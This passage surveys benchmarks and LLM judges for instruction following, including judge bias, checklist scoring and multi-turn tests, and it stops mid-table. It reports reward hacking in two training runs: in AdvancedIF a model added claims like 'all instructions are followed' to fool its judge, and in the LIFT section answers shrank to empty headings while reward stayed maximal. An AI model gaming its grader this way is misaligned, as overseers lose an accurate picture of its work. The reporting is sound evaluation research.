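Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 agreed with people only about 70% of the time when the two models being judged were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart.

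### Position, length and familiar text

The same team found that a judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75.0% of the time. This is a severe test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The usual remedy is to ask the judge once in each order and declare a tie unless the same answer wins both times.

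That remedy produces many ties when the bias is strong. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families of older open models, and the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict on about half of the pairs, so a higher rate suggests a systematic preference for a position. For Gemma 2, the rate was 78.8%, so the remedy would turn nearly four in five of its comparisons into ties.

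LLM judges from 2026 do better and hardly change their verdicts when the answers swap places, according to Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. But order affected all eight of the typed decision models they tested, a newer and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the accuracy of a typical one from 99% to 42%, which makes such models a risky choice for grading instructions about tone.

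Length can also mislead a judge. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

A third suspicion is that judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to decide whether this was bias. A judge may rate its own family's answers highly because they are good. In data from Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than it supported the other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the best overall. The team therefore compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. All four families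 showed such a gap, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge graded its own answers.

Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. A judge gave each token in its own family's answers roughly twice the probability it gave to tokens in other families' answers. Once the team allowed for this predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

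### Correcting a win rate for length

AlpacaEval, another automatic test from 2023, scores a model by its win rate against a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. Both models answer each instruction, and a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

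Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that length alone could move this number a long way. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It has three steps:

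1. Collect the judge's verdicts, along with the lengths of both answers to each instruction.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdict: probability of a win = logistic(model + length + instruction). The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each instruction, and average the results.

The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before.

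Suppose a model is as good as the baseline but writes longer answers, so that its model and instruction terms are 0 and its length term is, say, 0.6. Its uncorrected win rate is logistic(0.6), or about 65%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(0), or 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The ranking of 38 models also moved closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement was borderline (p = 0.07).

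Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a user wants to compare answers of equal length. This assumption fits poorly with instructions that set a length. If the nurse asks for fewer than 200 words, a judge should mark down a 260-word answer, but the formula would treat some of that penalty as bias.

### LLMBar: the polished answer that misses the point

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. It has 419 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair follows the instruction.

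One instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer is "There was an independence referendum." The other answer is a fluent paragraph on Catalonia's location, language and politics that never mentions the referendum.

The team drew 100 "natural" pairs from existing collections of human preferences, and discarded or rewrote pairs in which neither answer was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are adversarial. For the largest group of these, the team searched for a second instruction that closely resembled the first. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4, and its neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. A weak model answered the original, and a stronger source supplied the answer to the neighbour. The pair thus sets "96" against a well-written explanation of the formula. (The weak model had actually answered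 144, and the team corrected it by hand.)

Next, the team collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from judges based on ChatGPT and threw the pair out if most were right. People then checked the remaining pairs. Two experts who had not built the set agreed on 94% of a sample of 80. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with 63% agreement on MT-Bench, but that figure includes ties. Agreement on MT-Bench was 81% for votes without ties, which is a fairer comparison.

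The table gives the judges' accuracy, averaged over both orders of the answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, with written rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4, with rules, its own questions and its own answer | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0% | 38.0% |

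ChatGPT's 32% is partly a product of the filter, which kept the pairs that fooled ChatGPT, so GPT-4's results are more informative. Much of GPT-4's improvement came from a few rules in the prompt, mainly that it should put following the instruction faithfully ahead of helpfulness and detail. In the best version, GPT-4 also wrote up to three questions about what a good answer to the particular instruction needs, and drafted its own answer for comparison. Asking it to reason before its verdict did worse than the rules alone (76.6% on the adversarial pairs), because the reasoning often focused on how polished the wrong answer was.

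Some of the "objective" labels are open to dispute. For the instruction "Make up a nickname for me", the answer labelled as better in LLMBar asks the user for an interesting fact, and the other offers the nickname "Nickname". The second answer is useless, but it does literally what the user asked, so the label depends on a judgment about what the user meant.

### IF-RewardBench: ranking several answers

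By 2026, strong judges scored close to the top of LLMBar's scale. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) set a harder task, partly because judges used in reinforcement learning have to rank many answers to one prompt, not just choose the better of two.

IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions, with about five constraints each. They include conversations and prompts with standing instructions from a developer. For each instruction, a single model wrote eight answers, which limits differences in style. When a program couldn't check a constraint, two trained annotators judged it separately, and an inspector resolved disagreements.

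From these labels, the team built a preference graph, a diagram with an arrow from a worse answer to a better one. An arrow exists only if the better answer meets every constraint that the worse one meets, and at least one more. Here are four invented answers to the nurse's prompt:

| Answer | Under 200 words | Includes "antibodies" | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
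| C | no | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |

A beats the other three, and B beats D. There is no arrow between B and C because, although B meets more constraints, a nurse who cares mainly about tone might choose C. C and D are also unconnected. Reviewers then removed doubtful arrows, such as those where the worse answer was better written, leaving 9,145.

The main score is Kendall's correlation. Among the pairs that the graph orders, it is roughly the share that the judge orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, adjusted for ties. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one about 0. Without ties, a score of 0.6 means the judge ordered 80% of the pairs correctly.

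| Judge | Ranking, constraint by constraint | Ranking, whole answers | Detecting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.755 | – | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.531 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.336 |

The last column is an F1 score, which combines the share of real violations the judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 is 0.909 for constraints the answer met, but only 0.681 for violations. The answers met 74.6% of all constraints, so a judge that passed everything would be right about three-quarters of the time without finding any violations.

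Judges ranked answers better when they checked one constraint at a time than when they compared whole answers, which supports the use of yes/no checklists. Taking the majority of seven verdicts raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484, and nine verdicts did no better. All the reward models scored below 0.2.

The judges were fairly good at grading numerical and format constraints, which a program can often check. They fell furthest behind people on style and on whether an answer suited a described situation, where testers have no program to use instead. Answers from stronger models were also harder to grade. Newer judges have appeared since, but the answers they grade have also improved.

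### Three judges, the same answers

*ComplexIF*, from November 2026, shows how these errors affect a published score. Besides its program-checked tasks, it has 1,471 tasks with yes/no requirements, such as keeping to a persona, which are scored by the prompt-level pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B graded the same saved answers from 14 models. The table gives the pass rates for four of the 14 models.

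| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of individual requirements, but a model's highest and lowest scores from different judges were 7.1 points apart on average. Small disagreements can shift scores this much because an average task has about seven requirements, and a model that fails any one of them fails the whole task.

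The raw agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges that each passed 92% of requirements at random, without reading the answers, would both pass 84.6% and both fail 0.6%, so they would agree about 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 94.5% of the requirements that a program did not decide. That is 9.5 points above chance out of a possible 15, which gives a kappa of about 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reported kappas for the three pairs of judges range from 0.53 to 0.64. The human annotators for IF-RewardBench had a kappa of 0.67 before they discussed their differences, though they judged different material.

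Despite this, the judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 or more. Individual disagreements largely average out over thousands of requirements, and a strict judge lowers every model's score. The models' scores also span more than 20 points, so a shift of about seven points across all of them changes few rankings. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues also found that five models kept the same order under three judges, although Mistral Large's win rate ranged from 28.2% to 45.5% depending on the judge.

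The shift varies somewhat between models, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.8 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 3.6 points lower when GPT-5.5 was. Claude Opus 4.6 may favor models from its own family, but the evidence is weak because it scored a small Gemma model almost as generously.

### Using judged scores

Judged scores are good enough to compare models when the same judge grades all of them with the same prompt and the scores differ by more than a few points. Averaging several judges' scores, as *ComplexIF* does, makes the result depend less on any one judge.

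A score means little unless the report names the judge. A model that rises from 61% to 68% between two reports may not have improved if the reports used different judges, and a rule such as "release the model once it passes 70%" could lead to opposite decisions under GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Single verdicts are less reliable still. Even the two judges that agreed most often differed on about one judged requirement in 18, so a clinic should not let one judge approve its leaflets without a person reading them.

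Agreement among judges also does not show that they are right. The correlations of 0.97 compare language models with one another, so they would be just as high if all three shared a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers.

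## InFoBench and AdvancedIF: scoring by checklist

A checklist splits an instruction into yes/no requirements, which a judge then grades one by one. In IF-RewardBench, judges ranked answers better when they used a checklist. A checklist can include requirements that no program can check, as well as the request itself, which IFEval and IFBench don't score.

### How InFoBench splits an instruction

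Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, published 500 instructions with 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction tells the model to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten customers, half of them positive and half negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. The checklist has eight questions:

1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
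2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

A single two-sentence review gets a "no" on question 3. Question 1 covers the request. A similar checklist for the nurse's leaflet would include "Does the text explain how vaccines work?", and the six-word answer about friendly antibodies would fail it.

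A subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them. About half of the instructions are easy and come from earlier research, averaging 2.7 questions each. The other half are new and harder, averaging 6.3.

The score is the decomposed requirements following ratio (DRFR):

DRFR = requirements met / requirements asked

Both counts run over the whole test, so this is a constraint-level pass rate in which the request also counts.

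### One answer, three scores

A harder instruction asks for two DNA strands, each 24 letters long with equal numbers of A, C, G and T. In every block of six letters in the first strand, the first half should be mostly A and G (the purines) and the second half mostly C and T (the pyrimidines). The second strand must pair with the first, A with T and C with G.

GPT-4 Turbo gave AGCCTA GTCGAC TAGCTA GCCGAT as the first strand. Human experts graded its answer, and so did GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo itself.

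| Requirement | Experts | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strands of DNA | yes | yes | yes |
| 24 letters in each strand | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal numbers of A, C, G and T | no | no | no |
| Purines dominate every first half | no | yes | yes |
| Pyrimidines dominate every second half | no | yes | no |
| Second strand pairs correctly | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | 3/6 = 50% | 5/6 = 83% | 4/6 = 67% |

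The experts are right. The first strand has seven Cs and five Ts, and its second block, GTCGAC, breaks both rules about halves.

The total can also be correct when some of the verdicts are wrong. For GPT-3.5's answer to the same instruction, the experts and GPT-4 both judged that four of the six requirements were met, but disagreed on two of the six.

### Comparing GPT-4 with human graders

To test the method, three experts graded five models' answers to 50 of the instructions. They first gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, then went through its checklist. Qin and colleagues turned both kinds of grade into comparisons between pairs of models (better, equal or worse) and measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.28 for the overall scores and 0.53 for the checklists. The experts had already read every answer before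 they reached the checklist, which may account for some of the gain.

The experts' grading took 24 hours and cost $1,416. GPT-4 did the same grading in an hour for $19.40 and matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions. Crowd workers cost $187.50 and matched it on 84%.

The experts' majority verdict is an unreliable standard, however, because they split over at least two of the five models' answers on 30% to 40% of the questions. Some questions used vague terms such as "around 250 words" or "appealing". GPT-4 also made clear errors, such as accepting a 17-character string as having 20 characters. In another case, it confirmed that an eviction notice named the tenant when the model had only restated the request and written no notice.

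With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4 Turbo met 89.4% of the requirements on the full test, and the weakest of six models, Vicuna 13B, met 78.4%. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, every score fell by four to six points, but the order of the models stayed the same. The models did best on requirements about content and style and worst on those about numbers and unusual language rules.

### When one requirement depends on another

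DRFR scores each requirement separately, but in many instructions a later step makes sense only if the earlier one succeeded. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench to cover such cases, with 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions. Some instructions are chains of tasks. Others have branches, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

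ComplexBench changes a question's verdict to "no" if the answer failed any of that question's prerequisites. It then computes the DRFR from the adjusted verdicts.

One instruction asks for song lyrics about Beijing tourism in double quotation marks, then for two comments of about 20 words each that strongly praise the song. Suppose a model writes a tourist advertisement instead of a song, puts it in quotation marks and adds two admiring comments. A lenient judge might grade it like this:

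| Question | Depends on | Judged alone | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it write song lyrics? | – | no | no |
| 2. Are they about Beijing tourism? | – | yes | yes |
| 3. Are they in double quotation marks? | – | yes | yes |
| 4. Do two comments follow? | 1 | yes | no |
| 5. Do they strongly praise the song? | 1 | yes | no |
| 6. Are they about 20 words each? | 1 | yes | no |
| Score | | 5/6 = 83% | 2/6 = 33% |

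The rule removes the credit for praising a song that doesn't exist. It doesn't affect questions 2 and 3, although they concern the same missing lyrics, because in a chain it makes only the later task depend on the earlier one.

The rule was tested on 500 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better answer overall or a tie. The checklist scores agreed with people on 61.4% of the pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it, a modest net gain of 20 pairs. A judge that gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 agreed on 51.2%.

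ComplexBench also uses programs for the 17% of questions that they can decide. A judge first copies out the relevant passage, such as the two comments, and a program then counts its words. On these questions, this method agreed with people 95.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the judge alone.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1% on instructions that only list constraints, 76.6% on chains and 67.5% on instructions with both chains and branches. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since only chains and branches have prerequisites, and one error there can lose the model several points. A separate test gives better evidence that branches are hard. Wen and colleagues grouped instructions that differed only in the condition, so a different branch was correct in each. When the branches were nested, GPT-4 Turbo got every version right in only 14.9% of the groups.

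### AdvancedIF: longer conversations and a stricter score

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, contains 1,645 human-written prompts. Each prompt's writer also wrote its checklist of up to 20 requirements, so the list should reflect what the writer meant. Reviewers then checked the lists. The team kept only prompts that a model had failed on, so the test is hard by design.

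The prompts cover three settings. In the first, a single message contains at least six instructions. In the second, the model must follow instructions from earlier in a conversation. In the third, the instructions are in a system prompt, which a developer places before the conversation. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether the response meets each requirement, and the score is the prompt-level pass rate. The scores below are for models that reasoned at length before answering.

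| Setting | Prompts | Turns per conversation | Requirements per list | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Earlier conversation | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| System prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Average | | | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 63.8% |

AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing scoring is severe. In one conversation, a user asked for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, with each trail's name in bold, italics and underlining. One answer met six of the seven requirements but put the names in bold without italics or underlining. It would get 86% under InFoBench's metric, but it fails in AdvancedIF.

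He and colleagues conclude that conversations are harder than single messages. The checklists differ in length, though, and a longer one is harder to pass in full. If GPT-5 met each requirement independently, its 86.9% on single messages would mean that it met about 98% of them. At that rate, it would pass about 89% of the prompts with earlier instructions and 83% of those with system prompts. It scored 73.9% and 72.8%, so checklist length explains some of the drop for system prompts and none of the drop for earlier instructions. The conversation tasks in ComplexIF, a later test, are built from AdvancedIF prompts.

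### Paying a model for a full checklist

A checklist can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, much as verifiers do in verifier-reward training. He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick this way, in three steps:

1. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of human checklists, so that it could write lists for new prompts. Its F1 score against human lists rose from 0.64 to 0.79.
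2. They trained another copy to judge answers, using people's verdicts on individual requirements. Its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, about the same as o3-mini's 0.72.
3. They rewarded the model being trained with 1 point if the judge passed every requirement and 0 otherwise.

The model's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its score on MultiChallenge, another group's test of long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. Its IFEval score barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%).

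A reward equal to the share of requirements met did worse, at 53.6%. The team suggests that the strict reward pushes the model to satisfy the whole list, and that partial credit adds noise from the judge's mistakes. But AdvancedIF uses all-or-nothing scoring too, which favours a model trained on the same rule. The category scores behind this comparison also look unreliable. Partial credit left the single-message score at 49.8%, well below the untrained model's 60.7%, and the three category scores for a mixed reward average 52.8%, not the reported 55.7%.

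In the team's early experiments, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. When asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, one version explained after each joke which requirements the joke met, then revised the set and printed it again. The team reports that it fixed the problem by adding two questions to every checklist, one on whether the answer was free of odd self-evaluation and one on whether it was complete.

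### LIFT: content requirements, section by section

LIFT, a document-drafting test that Goldstein and colleagues published in October 2026, uses both a program and a judge for grading. Its 784 tasks each name a topic, and most include an outline. In a task on the Ice Hockey World Championships, one section must trace the event back to its first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be written in German. A program checks the last two constraints and a judge checks the first. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and the other constraints together count for 90%.

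Limiting a constraint to one section makes it easier to judge. People checked 305 pieces of text, each against one constraint, and accepted 227. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 292 when given the full task and the full answer. When it was given only the relevant passage, its F1 score rose from 0.54 to 0.73, which is still well short of full agreement with people.

GPT-5.5 averaged 96% on LIFT tasks with an outline and 71% on tasks without one, where the constraints apply to the whole answer. Goldstein and colleagues found the same kind of gap for all but one model when they compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, so the number of constraints does not explain it. Conflicts between constraints might explain it. The task generator does not check for conflicts, and ten constraints on one text have more chances to conflict than ten spread over several sections.

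The content requirements matter most in training, where they kept the model's answers from collapsing. When the team trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, which rewards only what verifiers check, its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 while its reward stayed near the maximum. Some answers were just empty headings. When the model was trained on LIFT's own training set, the median stayed above 380 words. Training on LIFT raised the model's score by 39.9 points on LIFT itself, but the gains carried over only slightly to other tests, with 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench.

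### Should the request be on the list?

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* criticises InFoBench for mixing the ability to follow instructions with the ability to do the task. A model that tries to comply may still fail the DNA task because it cannot balance purines. The paper instead proposes attaching up to 20 constraints to each writing task, drawn from a fixed set of 21 reusable ones, such as short paragraphs or a given tone.

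Goldstein and colleagues answer that leaving the request out of the score encourages empty responses, and their training results support this. Testers can serve both aims by labeling the requirements. InFoBench marks each question as content, format, number, style or language, so a tester can report the content questions separately.

### Who writes the list, and what it leaves out

A judge can grade only the requirements on its checklist. InFoBench gives its judge the answer, the checklist questions and any text the instruction refers to, but not the instruction itself, so the judge cannot detect a requirement that an expert left off the checklist.

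The AdvancedIF team deliberately avoided prompts that also test factual knowledge. The checklist for the Ozarks hikes covers whether every hike has a time in the right format, but not whether the time is correct, so an answer with invented times could pass. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not cover truthfulness or harm.

Experts can write only a limited number of checklists, so Goldstein and colleagues generate theirs automatically, which lets anyone extend the test to new topics. The generated constraints may clash, however, and a generated checklist can miss items a person would have included, as the F1 score of 0.79 for Meta's generator shows.

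### Equal weights and lost qualities

In the hotel example, three of the eight questions concern the summary, so an answer without a summary loses 37.5% of the score. Any answer that fails question 1 must also fail question 2. The weight of a requirement therefore depends on how finely the writer split it. *TOWER* (2024) has GPT-4 Turbo arrange InFoBench's requirements in a tree so that they can have different weights. LIFT sets only the relative weight of outline and content. All-or-nothing scoring avoids choosing weights, but it penalizes a missing underline as much as a missing hike.

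Splitting can also hide faults that appear only in the whole answer. Ten hotel reviews could repeat one another almost word for word and still earn eight yeses. In LIFT, the judge reads one section at a time, so it cannot see that two sections contradict each other. A tester could add a question about the whole answer, as AdvancedIF does with its two extra questions. But "Is the answer clean and complete?" is much easier to answer than "Is it helpful?", and Qin and colleagues note that it is hard to agree on what "helpful" means.

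## ComplexIF: several constraints across a conversation

A user who wants a leaflet might set a word limit in the first message, ask for a warmer tone in the third and expect both to hold in the fifth. AdvancedIF's scores suggested that models do worse in such conversations than on single messages. A model may fail because it loses track of an early constraint or because it cannot meet all the constraints in one answer. To tell these causes apart, a test has to vary conversation length and the number of constraints separately.

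Early tests increased the number of turns and the number of instructions together. *Multi-IF* (He et al., 2024) extended IFEval's prompts to conversations of three turns, a turn being one user message and the model's reply, and translated them into seven more languages. All 14 models tested failed more often with each turn, but this could reflect the longer conversation, the added instructions or both. Three turns are also no longer difficult for the best models. On *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese that adds constraints over three turns, two Gemini 3 models still scored at least 95% on the last turn, although Qwen3 235B fell from 92% to 68%.

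ComplexIF's designers set the number of constraints and the number of turns independently.

### From a borrowed request to a finished task

ComplexIF's main set has 1,245 tasks with constraints that a program can check. Each task goes through the same steps:

1. A language model takes a request from an earlier test, such as InFoBench, and strips out every requirement about form, leaving only a topic.
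2. A second model, the user simulator, plans four to ten user messages about the topic that ask only for content.
3. A program draws one to three of IFBench's constraints. The first goes into the opening message and the others into later ones. A model works each constraint into the wording of its message, and a program discards the task if a number or quoted phrase has changed.
4. A strong model plays the assistant, while the simulator adjusts each planned message to fit what the assistant has said. GPT-5.4 played this part for 1,010 of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 for 235.
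5. The strong model writes up to eight answers to the last message. The task survives only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

The tested model then receives the whole conversation, including the strong model's earlier replies, and answers the last message. It passes if its answer meets every constraint from every turn.

In one task, the user asks for a poem about nature and love in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. In the third message, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must open the next. In the fourth, the user asks only for a more timeless version and repeats neither rule. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule but failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

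The second set contains the checklist tasks that the three LLM judges graded. Claude Opus 4.6 modelled them on AdvancedIF prompts, writing new conversations and lists of up to 20 requirements, and the designers applied the same eight-try filter. In one task, the model follows a system prompt to play Pixel, a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who must admit this when a user asks about later trends. In the fifth message, the user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro met five of the six requirements, including the playful tone and the emoji, but failed the task because it presented its advice as current.

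### What 14 models scored

The table gives prompt-level pass rates for six of the 14 models and the average for all 14. The checklist scores are averages over three judges.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All program-checked tasks | Checklist tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.4% | 22.8% | 36.2% | 70.9% |
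| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 19.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Average of 14 | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 64.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on the program-checked tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on the checklists. Comparisons between proprietary and open models need care. The five proprietary models reasoned before answering, while all the open models except GPT-OSS 120B answered directly. This favours the proprietary models because reasoning raises scores on this test. However, nearly 4% of the proprietary models' answers were empty, sometimes because the provider filters certain prompts, and empty answers count as failures.

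No model solved 421 of the 1,168 tasks that the designers examined for difficulty, even though a strong model had solved every one of them when the designers built the test. This can happen because the strong model had eight tries at each task. If it meets a task's constraints in only one answer out of 20, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.95⁸). The filter shows that a task is possible, but the same model may still usually fail it.

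### Multiplying the pass rates

If a model met each constraint with probability q, independently of the others, it would pass a task with k constraints with probability qᵏ. The average model passes 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, so it would pass 0.334² = 11.2% of the tasks with two and 0.334³ = 3.7% of those with three. It actually passes 20.5% and 12.5%.

Part of the difference arises because individual constraints are easier in tasks with more than one. Models met 33.4% of the constraints in one-constraint tasks, 40.1% in two-constraint tasks and 37.6% in three-constraint tasks. A fairer prediction therefore raises each model's constraint-level pass rate on the tasks in question to the power k, then averages over the models.

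| Prompt-level pass rate | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from tasks with one constraint | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Predicted from the constraints in the same tasks | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Observed | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Models still score above the second prediction, by about three points with two constraints and six with three. *ComplexIF* reports nearly the same margins and attributes them to differences between tasks. Some tasks make all their constraints hard to meet, so a model that breaks one tends to break the others too. Two failures in the same answer fail only one task, instead of the two they would fail in separate answers.

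The filter probably contributes as well. Suppose the strong model meets a hard constraint in one answer out of ten. A task with only that constraint has a 57% chance of passing the filter in eight tries. A task with two such constraints, if they are independent, has only an 8% chance, because one answer in 100 meets both. The filter therefore tends to leave easier constraints in tasks that have several. It also removes pairs of constraints that clash, since no answer can meet both, and those pairs would have lowered the observed rate below the product.

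*ComplexIF* takes the roughly flat constraint-level pass rate as a sign that adding constraints does not make each one harder to meet. But if the larger tasks use easier constraints, a flat rate could hide the added difficulty of combining them. A cleaner test would put the same constraint into the same conversation twice, once alone and once with other constraints.

The same calculation works for the checklist tasks. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, and a task has 6.8 of them on average, so if each requirement were met independently of the others, the pass rate would be 0.906^6.8, or about 51%. Accounting for variation in list length raises this to about 53%. The observed average is 64.5%. The gap is widest for the longest lists, with 15 to 20 requirements, where the expected pass rate under independence is about 6% and models passed 28.3%, though only 24 tasks have lists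 that long.

Requirements on a checklist often depend on one another, which would produce this clustering. If Pixel forgets its persona, it may lose the tone, the emoji and the hashtags together. The judge also grades a whole list in one call, so one misreading of an answer could affect several verdicts. As with the constraints, the filter keeps only lists that a single answer by Claude Opus 4.6 has met in full.

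The all-or-nothing rule thus lowers scores a good deal, but less than multiplication suggests. It isn't the main reason the program-checked scores are low, since the average model already fails two-thirds of the tasks with only one constraint.

### Four turns or ten

*ComplexIF* finds no effect of conversation length on the program-checked tasks. The share of models that solve a task rises by 0.53 points with each extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the rise could easily be due to chance. A decline of more than about two points between four and ten turns would be hard to reconcile with these data. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those given just before the last message.

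However, ComplexIF has no single-message version of its tasks, so it cannot measure how much a conversation lowers scores. A comparison with IFBench suggests that it may lower them somewhat. Seven open models averaged 39.3% on IFBench's single-turn prompts and 29.8% on ComplexIF's one-constraint tasks, even though IFBench's prompts have slightly more constraints. The gap of about ten points could mean that the first few turns lower scores and later turns have no further effect. It could also reflect a different mix of constraint types, because ComplexIF limits each type to 50 tasks.

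### SEQUOR: fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found a steady decline over much longer conversations. They extracted constraints from real chats and kept 1,446 that suited many tasks, that models rarely met by accident and that three judges could grade consistently. They then simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which an invented person asks for help throughout the day. An LLM judge checked every reply against all the constraints in force at that turn.

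The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last, both averaged over 11 models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Constraints in the conversation | Average fall | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
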